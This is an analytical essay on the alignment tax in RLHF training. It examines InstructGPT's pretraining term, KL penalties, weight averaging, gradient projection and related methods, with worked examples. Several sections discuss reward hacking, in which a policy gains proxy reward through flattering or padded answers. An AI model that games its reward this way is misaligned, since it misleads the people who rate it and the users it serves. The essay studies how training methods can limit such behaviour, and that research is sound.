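Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, develops the argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). He separates the loss of performance from two other taxes, the expense of aligning a model and the delay before its release. If several companies have equally capable pretrained models and one company's model loses some translation ability through alignment training, customers who need translations have a reason to go to a competitor with a less aligned model. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be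 prohibitive in such a market, because customers can easily switch from one company's API to another's.

He also proposes measuring the performance loss by the extra compute needed to make up for it. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 sampling on every request to match the unaligned one, it uses twice the compute, which is a tax of 100%. This measure is more useful to a business than a difference in F1, but it works only for losses that extra sampling can repair.

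Most of OpenAI's customers would hardly have noticed the benchmark losses, because classification and question answering made up about 18% of API use, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Labellers preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so alignment training clearly improved responses to typical requests. The argument about adoption therefore applies to the minority of customers who depend on a weakened ability, and to developers who might skip alignment training because of the losses.

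### How the two gradients are combined

Ouyang and colleagues trained the PPO-ptx models as follows:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the labellers' demonstrations for two passes, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. A frozen copy of the result became the reference policy, with β = 0.02.
2. The policy wrote 512 responses at a time, which they split at random into eight minibatches of 64.
3. For each minibatch, they computed the PPO gradient, which gives the change in each parameter that would raise the PPO objective fastest. They then computed the gradient for predicting passages of pretraining text and multiplied it by γ = 27.8.
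4. They added the two gradients together and updated the policy with the sum.
5. They continued until the policy had written 256,000 responses, or episodes.

That makes 500 batches and about 4,000 updates. There were roughly 31,000 different prompts, so the policy responded to each about eight times.

For every episode, OpenAI drew eight pretraining examples at random from the data used to train GPT-3. A minibatch of 64 responses therefore came with 512 pretraining examples, and a whole run used about two million. In its announcement, OpenAI described this total as a small fraction of GPT-3's original data, but within each update the pretraining examples outnumbered the policy's responses eight to one.

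Adding the gradients lets each objective limit the other. Suppose the PPO gradient for one parameter is 0.50 and the pretraining gradient is −0.01. Multiplying the pretraining gradient by 27.8 gives −0.28, so the sum is 0.22. The parameter still moves in the direction that raises the reward, but the gradient is less than half as large as it would be with PPO alone. If the pretraining gradient for another parameter is zero, the pretraining term doesn't limit how PPO changes it.

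The pretraining and reward gradients have different scales, so a γ of 27.8 doesn't mean that pretraining mattered 28 times as much as the reward, and γ can't be compared directly with β.

Even with the extra passages, the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx run used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.) These figures and the benchmark scores are for the research models. OpenAI says the versions in its API used the same human feedback data but a slightly different training method.

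### How much performance the term restored

PPO-ptx recovered all of the few-shot performance loss on SQuADv2, matching GPT-3. It recovered about three quarters of the few-shot loss on DROP and translation, where it remained 2 and 3 points behind GPT-3, respectively. It scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

HellaSwag may have benefited most because its evaluation compares the probabilities that a model gives to the four continuations, and the pretraining term trains those probabilities directly. The model doesn't write an answer, so the form of an answer can't affect the score.

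Larger gaps remained when the prompt had no worked examples. PPO-ptx was about 4 points behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2, 5 on translation and 12 on DROP. PPO alone had lost 14 points on DROP, and the pretraining term recovered only 2 of them. If much of the DROP gap comes from the form of the answers, more pretraining data might not close it.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that PPO-ptx still trailed GPT-3 on these three benchmarks and call for more work to remove the regressions. In its announcement, however, OpenAI claims that academic benchmarks show no loss of GPT-3's abilities. The scores support the weaker claim that the pretraining term removed most of the drop in performance when the prompt contained worked examples.

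The models in the plain PPO and PPO-ptx columns may differ in learning rate as well as γ, because the team tried several rates for each method and kept the checkpoints that people rated highest. The experiments on γ give a cleaner comparison.

### Raising γ or raising β

OpenAI varied the pretraining loss coefficient, γ, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, along with the average reward on held-out prompts. At γ of 20 or more, performance on both benchmarks recovered fully. Higher values reduced the reward, but only slightly over part of that range. Some tasks' scores depended more strongly on γ than others. People's ratings of the responses hardly changed with the exact value, and 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes.

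OpenAI used SQuADv2 and DROP to test values of γ, so the recovery on those two benchmarks could partly reflect tuning. The other benchmarks are better evidence that the pretraining term works more generally. On QuAC, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 45.4 with worked examples, plain PPO scored 36.0 and PPO-ptx scored 47.0. PPO-ptx also recovered most of the loss in translation.

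Ouyang and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, raising β to keep the whole policy closer to where it started. They set γ to zero on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. The reward fell substantially, but performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered.

The reference policy in these runs was the original GPT-3, so the penalty pulled the policy back toward GPT-3's own responses. A penalty measured from the supervised model can at best preserve that model, without recovering anything it had already lost. The team found similar results with either reference.

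Under the best policy for a KL penalty with coefficient β, the odds of a response over one that scores 1 point lower are e^(1/β) times what they are under the reference model. At β = 0.02, this factor is e⁵⁰, so the penalty hardly restrains a fully trained policy. At β = 2, it is only 1.65, so a policy trained to that optimum would respond to the training prompts much as GPT-3 does and lose most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. The actual runs may have stopped short of this optimum, since they started from a fine-tuned model and had to move back towards GPT-3.

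The comparison shows that the pretraining term worked better than a larger KL penalty computed on customer prompts. Ouyang and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that the pretraining data distribution is critical for fixing the regressions, but the two methods differ in both the text they use and the training objective they apply to it. To separate these effects, the team could have computed a KL penalty towards GPT-3 on pretraining text, or trained the policy to predict a different body of ordinary text. If the KL penalty on pretraining text had worked as well as the pretraining term, the choice of text would be the important difference.

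### How much pretraining data, and for how long

With γ held constant, using more pretraining examples per episode makes the gradient less noisy, because it averages over more passages, but doesn't change the average strength of the pretraining term. Going from four examples per episode to eight should reduce the noise by a factor of about 1.4, and going from four to 32 by a factor of about 2.8.

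The team tried ratios of four, eight and 32. With four examples, the policy often became worse at predicting pretraining text during the run, even though the pretraining term was meant to prevent this. With 32, people rated the responses more highly in preliminary experiments, but training took several times as long. Eight was a compromise that still doubled the training time compared with plain PPO. In Leike's terminology, the pretraining term lowers the performance tax but makes development more expensive.

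Adding pretraining data also made training more stable. For the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models, the team tried learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵. Without pretraining data, every run with a rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. Runs with pretraining data were less sensitive to the rate. A steady gradient towards predicting ordinary text may have kept large updates from damaging the policy, but the team did not investigate the cause.

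The amount of pretraining data in the earlier supervised step made less difference. Ouyang and colleagues compared starting models trained with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data, for one or two passes over the demonstrations. Only the 10% mix stood out in human ratings, and PPO did not seem very sensitive to the choice of starting model.

The pretraining term slowed the loss of performance during longer training but did not stop it. The team ran PPO-ptx on the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual length, with three random seeds. The policy first scored above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2, then gradually fell slightly below it on both. The team found no benefit from training this model for more than 256,000 episodes, so they had little reason to accept the decline.

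### Why the two terms differ

A larger β may have failed because the KL penalty covers only the policy's own responses to the training prompts, while the pretraining term covers text the policy did not write, on every subject in the pretraining data. This is an interpretation, since Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how far their policies drifted on other text.

An invented example with one shared parameter shows how drift can escape the penalty. The parameter, θ, starts at 0. On a training prompt, the model chooses between two responses and gives the better one a probability of σ(θ + 2). In other text, it predicts which of two equally common words comes next and gives the first word a probability of σ(θ). Reinforcement learning then raises θ to 2.

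| | Training prompt | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at θ = 0 | 88% | 50% |
| Probability at θ = 2 | 98% | 88% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.07 nats | 0.33 nats |

The model was already fairly sure of its response to the training prompt, so its probabilities there change little. The same change in θ affects the other text much more, because the model was undecided there. Its average prediction loss on that text rises by 0.43, from 0.69 to 1.13. The KL penalty measures only the 0.07 nats on the training prompt, while the pretraining term includes the 0.43 increase.

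A larger β would also hold θ closer to 0, so this example alone doesn't explain why γ worked better. To explain that, the example needs a second way for the model to improve its response. Suppose another parameter φ, also starting at 0, affects only the training prompt, where the better response has probability σ(θ + φ + 2) and scores 1 point higher than the other. The reward and the KL penalty depend only on the sum θ + φ, and the best sum is 1/β. Ordinary gradient steps would raise θ and φ by equal amounts.

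| Training | θ | φ | Gain in average reward | Rise in loss on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| β = 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.5 with pretraining term | 0 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 |

Raising β to 2 limits changes to both parameters, which loses more than half of the reward and still leaves a little of the damage. The pretraining term limits changes only to θ, so φ can supply the whole gain in reward. The InstructGPT experiments showed the same pattern, in that a larger γ restored the benchmarks with little loss of reward and a larger β did not.

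In a real network, most parameters affect many kinds of text at once, which may be why a large γ reduced the reward somewhat. Training can also change the network in ways that barely affect responses to the training prompts but considerably alter other text. No value of β penalises these changes, which could explain why even β = 2 failed to restore benchmark performance.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives a geometric version of this idea, which assumes that a model represents safety and each ability as directions in a space. In this theory, the KL penalty limits only how far the model's internal representations can move. The performance lost on a task depends on how much the direction of alignment training overlaps with the direction that the task relies on. A tighter limit reduces this loss but also reduces the gain in alignment, whereas a change at right angles to the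 task's direction leaves the task unharmed.

The KL penalty and the pretraining term also differ in how strongly they penalise the policy for making a continuation rare. Lambert points out that the KL penalty averages over samples from the policy, while next-token training averages over a fixed set of text. Suppose the starting model gives two continuations a probability of 50% each, and the trained policy reduces one of them to 1%. The KL divergence is then 0.64 nats, and it could never exceed 0.69 however rare the continuation became. If half of the pretraining passages contain that continuation, the average prediction loss rises by 1.61 nats, and it would rise without limit as the continuation became rarer. A prediction loss therefore does more to stop the model forgetting how to produce something, even when both terms use the same text.

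*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which Lambert cites, reports experiments in which the KL divergence measured on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting of earlier tasks. Even so, a small penalty on that divergence may not prevent much forgetting. In the example with θ alone, the divergence on the training prompt predicts the damage elsewhere exactly, but it is only 0.07 nats, so a small penalty on it does little to discourage a loss of 0.43. Raising β would reduce the damage but also the reward. The experiments also measured divergence in the opposite direction from the InstructGPT penalty.

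### Truthfulness, labeller preference and reward hacking

TruthfulQA is a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. In human evaluations on it, most of the InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3 did. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, which did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. The pretraining term could explain this, because it rewards the policy for predicting internet text, including text that is false.

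Automatic scores allow a comparison with plain PPO. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the share of truthful answers changed as follows.

| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31% | 55% | 30% |
| 6 billion | 22% | 59% | 48% |
| 175 billion | 28% | 76% | 71% |

The pretraining term removed all of the gain from PPO at the smallest model size, but only a small part of it at the largest. The exact differences are uncertain because the scores come from models trained to rate the answers, and these models overstated the gains from PPO. The differences also depend on the prompt. With instructions to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the largest plain PPO model gave truthful answers 94% of the time, compared with 61% for PPO-ptx.

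PPO-ptx also returned to GPT-3's behaviour on CrowS-Pairs, a test for social bias. The test uses pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, and the score is highest, at 1, when a model assigns both sentences the same probability. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 0.410, plain PPO 0.326 and PPO-ptx 0.413, so PPO-ptx improved on plain PPO by this measure. The pretraining term seems to preserve GPT-3's tendencies whether or not they are desirable, as one would expect of an objective that doesn't assess quality.

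Labellers showed little preference between PPO and PPO-ptx responses. On prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. OpenAI wanted the differences to be small, since the pretraining data was meant to restore other abilities without making the responses less helpful. But the human ratings therefore provide no evidence of a benefit on ordinary requests.

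Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining term reduces reward hacking. It might help indirectly, since a policy that still predicts ordinary text well may be less likely to start producing strange phrases. But flattering or padded answers are ordinary text too, so the term does little to prevent them.

The closest evidence of over-optimisation comes from an experiment that varied β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, with the pretraining term included. People rated the responses poorly at both β = 0 and β = 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The KL penalty was therefore still needed alongside the pretraining term. The poor ratings at β = 0 could be due to over-optimisation, but OpenAI published no curve of reward against human ratings that would show this.

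Researchers could test directly whether the pretraining term reduces reward hacking by training policies with and without it at several values of β, continuing well past the point where quality normally peaks, and having people compare responses at equal proxy reward. If it did, people would prefer the PPO-ptx responses, and ratings of those responses would start to fall later in training.

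## Later tests and uses of pretraining terms

Alibaba also added a pretraining term to PPO when it trained its first Qwen chat models, but found less need for it than OpenAI had. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe close to InstructGPT's, with a learned reward, a KL penalty with β = 0.04, and a "pretrained gradient" to reduce the alignment tax. It reports that the KL penalty was strong enough to counter the tax on benchmarks outside code and mathematics, such as those for common sense and reading comprehension.

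Their practical advice agrees with OpenAI's. The pretraining gradient worked only with far more pretraining data than PPO data, and OpenAI had used eight pretraining examples per response. The coefficient also had to be chosen carefully, since a large value kept the policy from raising the reward and a small one barely reduced the alignment tax.

The finding about the KL penalty is harder to reconcile with InstructGPT, where the largest loss was on a reading comprehension test and even a KL coefficient of β = 2 did not repair it. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba limit their claim to the reward model they used, which could have pushed the policy in less damaging directions than InstructGPT's did. Qwen's pretraining data also included instructions with answers, so alignment training may have changed how Qwen answers benchmark questions less than it changed how GPT-3 does. Perhaps the penalty therefore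 had only a small loss to counter. The Qwen team give neither the pretraining term's coefficient nor any scores with and without the term.

### Large and small models

The alignment tax may also depend on model size. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained their 2022 assistants with a KL penalty and no pretraining term. RLHF made their small models worse on a range of benchmarks. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did about as well as before with worked examples in the prompt, and better without them.

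Qwen's published scores show a similar pattern. The table gives the change in score, in points out of 100, from each pretrained model to the chat model made from it.

| Test | 1.8B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.7 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | −4.4 | −4.2 | −0.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −1.7 | +2.4 | −2.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −2.5 | +7.3 | +11.6 |
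| BBH (reasoning) | −3.2 | +1.7 | +5.3 |

The smallest model's scores fell on all five tests, while the largest model's rose on three. These changes probably come from supervised fine-tuning alone, because Alibaba uses a separate name, Qwen-Chat-RLHF, for models that also went through PPO. They therefore don't show the effect of the pretraining gradient.

In InstructGPT, by contrast, the largest model lost the most. The choice of tests might explain the difference. Anthropic used mostly multiple-choice tests, in which a model only has to give the right option a high probability. On HellaSwag, which is also multiple-choice, PPO lowered the largest InstructGPT model's score by only about 3 points. SQuADv2 and DROP scores also depend on wording, so a large model that had thoroughly learned the labellers' preferred style could lose more points on them. Scoring the same models on both kinds of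 test would show how much of the disagreement comes from wording.

### Replaying old text or averaging weights

Researchers in continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another, use "replay" to mean mixing earlier training data into later training. The pretraining term is a form of replay. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared it with remedies that need no pretraining data.

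The researchers chose OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, partly because its pretraining data is public. They fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT and then aligned it using Anthropic's comparisons of assistant responses. The alignment tax they measured is the loss during the alignment step, so it excludes anything the model had already lost in fine-tuning. OpenAI had compared InstructGPT with the original GPT-3, so its comparison included losses from fine-tuning.

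Most of the experiments used rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead of PPO. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the model trained on these by next-token prediction. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores for common sense rose at first and then fell.

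Every remedy has a setting, such as the size of a penalty, that controls the trade-off between reward and retained ability. Comparing remedies at only one setting would not be very informative, so the team tried a range of settings for each and plotted benchmark scores against reward. The better remedy gives higher scores at the same reward.

The best curve in most comparisons came from averaging the model's parameters from before and after alignment. If θ₀ stands for the parameters before and θ for those after, the averaged model has parameters:

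(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

The averaged model is the fine-tuned model when α = 0 and the aligned one when α = 1. Averaging takes place after training, so a developer can try many values of α without retraining. It beat nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, and training only a small set of added weights. In PPO runs with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off.

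In tests by Lin and colleagues, replay was the closest competitor to model averaging. They mixed pretraining text into the training, using between a quarter and four times as much of it as alignment data. Replay gave a better trade-off curve than averaging for reading comprehension, but a worse one for common sense and translation.

They suggest that replay fell short because it covers so little of the original data. Their alignment data totalled 400 million tokens, so four times as much text is 1.6 billion, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining. (They put the share at 0.03% in one place and 0.01% in another.) Some abilities may hardly appear in such a small sample. But OpenAI also used only a small fraction of GPT-3's data, and its pretraining term recovered most of the lost translation performance, so low coverage is at best part of the explanation.

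A difference in strength could also explain the result. OpenAI multiplied the pretraining gradient by 27.8, while Lin and colleagues controlled the strength of replay only through the amount of text. They also used replay alongside next-token prediction on the selected responses, which is a different main objective from the one in PPO-ptx. The experiment shows that averaging can compete with a moderate amount of replay in a 3-billion-parameter model, but not how it would compare with PPO-ptx.

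The earlier example with two parameters suggests why averaging can keep most of the gain in reward while removing most of the added loss on other text. Training at β = 0.5 moved both θ and φ from 0 to 1, which raised the average reward by 0.10 and the loss on other text by 0.12. Averaging with α = 0.5 moves both parameters back to 0.5, which keeps 71% of the gain in reward but only 26% of the added loss. This is because the first half of the change brings most of the reward, while the added loss grows roughly with the square of θ. However, training with β = 1 would have led to the same policy, so the example doesn't explain why averaging did better than a larger KL penalty.

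Lin and colleagues use a simple classifier to offer an explanation of why averaging models can help. When two models do similar tasks using different features of the input, each of which sometimes fails, an averaged model can draw on both sets of features, which are less likely to fail together. The benefit is larger when the tasks are similar, but it disappears if both models already use the same features. Lin and colleagues reason that alignment and benchmark tasks have most in common in a network's early layers, which represent things like word meanings.

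To test this, they averaged only a third of the 26 layers at a time and left the rest as they were after alignment. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, and they saw the same effect in models trained with DPO and PPO. The theory covers a far simpler network than a language model, but the experiment supported a prediction based on it.

They then gave each third of the network its own value of α, chosen to make high-reward responses from the aligned model as probable as possible. They tested this on Zephyr-7B-β, an open model trained with DPO. With an average α of 0.2, its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Its win rate against a GPT-4 model, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the standard error is about 1 percentage point and this change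 could be chance. The team don't list the model's scores before DPO beside these, so it is unclear how large the gains are relative to the original tax.

They recommend α = 0.2 more generally, saying that it reduces the tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, the model then keeps only a fifth of the change alignment made to its parameters. In the two-parameter example, that would leave 36% of the reward gain. If real models lose almost no reward, either most of the reward comes from a very small change or their parameters behave quite differently from those in the example.

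The reward in these curves is also a proxy for human preference. If a policy gained part of its reward by padding its answers, averaging could remove that part. The curve would show this as a loss, although people might prefer the shorter answers. Human ratings at points along the curve would distinguish reward that reflects better answers from reward gained by exploiting the reward model.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

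How much replay a model needs depends partly on how it learns. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, found that forgetting grows with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. They argue that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning fits the demonstrations even when they take it far away.

If every response to a task is either right or wrong, and the reference policy is right with probability q, any policy that is always right has a divergence of at least log(1/q). A policy reaches this minimum by dropping the wrong responses and keeping the relative probabilities of the right ones. For example, the reference policy might write a correct response A 20% of the time, a different correct response B 5% of the time, and wrong responses otherwise.

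| Policy after training | A | B | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original proportions | 80% | 20% | 1.39 nats |
| Imitates demonstrations that all use A | 100% | 0% | 1.61 nats |
| Imitates demonstrations that all use B | 0% | 100% | 3.00 nats |

Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own samples, so it reinforces A more often than B and ends near one of the first two rows. The result of supervised fine-tuning depends on who wrote the demonstrations. If a teacher prefers B, the model has to move much further to reach the same accuracy.

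The InstructGPT results seem to contradict this, since plain PPO scored well below the supervised model on SQuADv2, although the two came from different supervised runs. The difference in rewards may explain this. With a right-or-wrong reward, a policy that is always right cannot increase its reward further, but a learned reward model gives almost every response a different score. If it scores B slightly above A, the best policy without a KL penalty always writes B, and the divergence is 3.00 nats, the same as for imitating a teacher who prefers B.

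Reinforcement learning should therefore cause less forgetting when many responses earn the same reward, as happens when a program checks answers. Along with the smaller risk of over-optimisation, this would help explain why developers who train on such rewards can do without a KL penalty.

However, Lin and colleagues found that DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses, caused a smaller alignment tax than the other methods they tried, so factors other than sampling from the current policy also matter.

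### Removing the part of an update that does harm

Replay and averaging limit or reverse the damage that updates cause, whereas a method from 2026 tries to change each update so that it causes none. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

The method, called OGPSA, needs a few small sets of examples of the abilities worth keeping. In the main experiments, one set contained helpful answers and another tested truthfulness, with about 200 examples in each. Training then repeats these steps:

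1. Compute the gradient of the prediction loss on each reference set. These gradients are the directions in which a small change affects the chosen abilities fastest.
2. Turn them into perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1, and drop any that nearly duplicates another.
3. Compute the safety gradient g and subtract the part that lies along those directions: g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂ − …
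4. Update the model with what remains. Recompute the directions every few steps, because they change as the model does.

A small update at right angles to a gradient leaves the corresponding loss almost unchanged. Of all such updates, the one in step 4 improves safety fastest. This applies Young's geometric account of the alignment tax.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised safety training on 10,000 examples. Higher scores are better in every column. StrongREJECT measures resistance to harmful requests, SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. "General data" means mixing in 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a set of instructions and answers.

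| Training | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Safety training only | 90.5 | 0.8 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| With weight averaging | 66.7 | 2.2 | 72.6 | 61.7 |
| With general data | 70.4 | 3.5 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| With gradient projection | 87.4 | 3.6 | 73.2 | 63.0 |

Gradient projection kept nearly all the gain in safety and restored most of what the model had lost on these tests. Weight averaging lost about half the safety gain, a much worse trade-off than Lin and colleagues found, though this table shows only one setting. Projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for safety training alone and 4 hours 5 minutes for safety training with general data.

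The general data consisted of instructions and answers, so this did not test a pretraining term. It also contained over five times as many tokens as the safety data, which may be why it diluted the safety training so much. Sun and colleagues list stronger baselines with matched compute as future work.

Their summary score averages the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it. In the experiment above, projection raises the summary score from 33.9% to 39.1%. The change on SimpleQA, from 0.8 to 3.6 correct answers in a hundred, alone contributes about 8.5 percentage points, more than the whole improvement. Losses elsewhere, mainly on another safety test, offset the rest of that gain. Projection still does better on the individual scores, but by less than the summary score suggests.

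The method protects only the abilities covered by its reference sets. In DPO runs, the SimpleQA score was 3.4 with both reference sets and 1.9 with only the set of helpful answers. When the directions were frozen at their initial values, the score was 1.5, about the same as with no projection.

The two-parameter example shows how projection differs from a pretraining term. At θ = 0 the model predicts the other text as well as it can, so the gradient on that text is zero and projection leaves the first step unchanged. Suppose that step moves θ to 0.1. The gradient on the other text now points along θ, so projection blocks any further change to θ, including a move back towards 0. The rest of the reward has to come from changing φ. A pretraining term would instead pull θ back towards 0.

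Sun and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning and DPO, not PPO. PPO against a learned reward can run much longer and move the policy much further, so the small effects that projection ignores in each step would have more time to build up.

### Whether a likelihood loss can restrain over-optimisation

These methods all address lost abilities. Liu, Lu and colleagues argue in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) that a likelihood loss, which trains a model to predict given text, might also help with over-optimisation if the text consists of responses that labellers preferred.

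They begin with the fact that many reward models fit the same comparisons about equally well but disagree about responses that no labeller has seen. A cautious developer could train the policy against whichever plausible reward model makes it look worst. To do so, choose the policy π that maximises the following quantity after an adversary has chosen the reward model r that minimises it:

average r over π's responses − average r over preferred responses − β KL(π, π₀) + η × loss(r)

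The last term is the ordinary reward-model loss on the comparisons, weighted by η. This term stops the adversary from choosing a reward model that contradicts the labellers. Because the average reward of the preferred responses is subtracted, the policy scores above zero only when its own average reward is higher.

This looks expensive to compute, but it reduces to something simple:

1. Under suitable conditions, the order of the two choices doesn't matter, so let the policy respond to a given r. As shown earlier, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, and its penalised reward is β log Z.
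2. For that policy, the reward of any response is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Subtracting the average reward of the preferred responses cancels β log Z.
3. What remains is −β times the average of log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) over the preferred responses y⁺. Since π₀ is fixed, making this small means making the preferred responses probable under π.
4. Writing the reward in the last term through π in the same way turns loss(r) into the DPO loss.

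The developer therefore has to minimise:

η × DPO loss − β × average of log π(y⁺|x)

The second part is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on preferred responses. Adding it to DPO has the same effect as training against the adversary, because the adversary can give a low score to any response the comparisons don't cover, so the policy gains nothing by shifting towards such responses.

The earlier example of the weakness that Rafailov and colleagues found in DPO compared two policies. One wrote A and B half the time each, and the other wrote each 10% of the time and an unseen third response the remaining 80%. The DPO loss was the same for both. The supervised loss averages 0.69 for the first policy and 2.30 for the second, so it favours the policy that writes only responses people have judged.

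Pretraining text would not help choose between the two policies here, because it does not show how to answer the prompt. Both policies might predict the text equally well, and the third response might even be closer to typical internet text. Preferred answers to customers' requests contain little French to translate, so training on them would do little to preserve the ability to translate. InstructGPT's pretraining term and the supervised loss of Liu and colleagues therefore protect different behaviour, although they have the same mathematical form.

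The argument also has limits as a defence against reward hacking. If labellers preferred flattering answers, the supervised loss makes flattery more probable, and the adversary has no plausible reward model that strongly penalises it. The derivation relies on choosing the reward and the policy together. Ordinary PPO fixes the reward model first, so adding the same loss to PPO might keep the policy nearer to judged responses but would not have the same guarantee.

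### A different kind of text in Kimi K2

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a "PTX loss" in the reinforcement learning of a model with about a trillion parameters, and cites InstructGPT for it. Moonshot's staff selected high-quality samples by hand for this loss instead of using random pretraining text.

Moonshot says the loss should keep the model from forgetting valuable data during reinforcement learning and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in that training. OpenAI's reason was closer to preventing forgetting. The concern about overfitting reflects a change in method, because K2 trained on many tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and a model could get better at those while getting worse at everything else.

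K2's main objective also gives such a loss more to do. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and training minimises the average of:

( r − r̄ − τ log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) )²

Here r̄ is the average reward of the responses to that prompt, and τ sets how strongly the objective discourages changes to the policy. The expression is zero when the log-ratio equals (r − r̄)/τ, so if a response scores above average, its log-probability should rise by that amount. The log-ratio compares the policy with π_old, the policy from the previous round, whereas InstructGPT's penalty compared it with a frozen starting model. Small changes can therefore add up over many rounds, as they can under PPO's clipping. The PTX loss is the only term in K2's objective that ties the model to something fixed.

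Carefully selecting samples by hand can leave out the false statements in raw pretraining text. Those statements may have kept OpenAI's smallest PPO-ptx model from becoming more truthful. But hand-selected samples can preserve only what the selectors think to include, while random pretraining text covers a wider range of material.

Moonshot uses other methods against reward hacking. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, K2 judges its own responses against written criteria, some of which "aim to eliminate reward hacking". Moonshot also updates this judge during training with results from tasks that a program can check, and penalises responses over a set length, which limits the incentive to write more.

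According to the report, the PTX loss substantially improved generalisation across domains, but the report gives no coefficient, number of samples or comparison with a run without the loss. It also doesn't specify whether the samples are documents or responses to prompts. The loss resembles OpenAI's pretraining term if they are mostly documents. If they are mostly good responses, it is closer to the supervised loss that Liu and colleagues analyse, and might also keep the policy near answers that people have approved.
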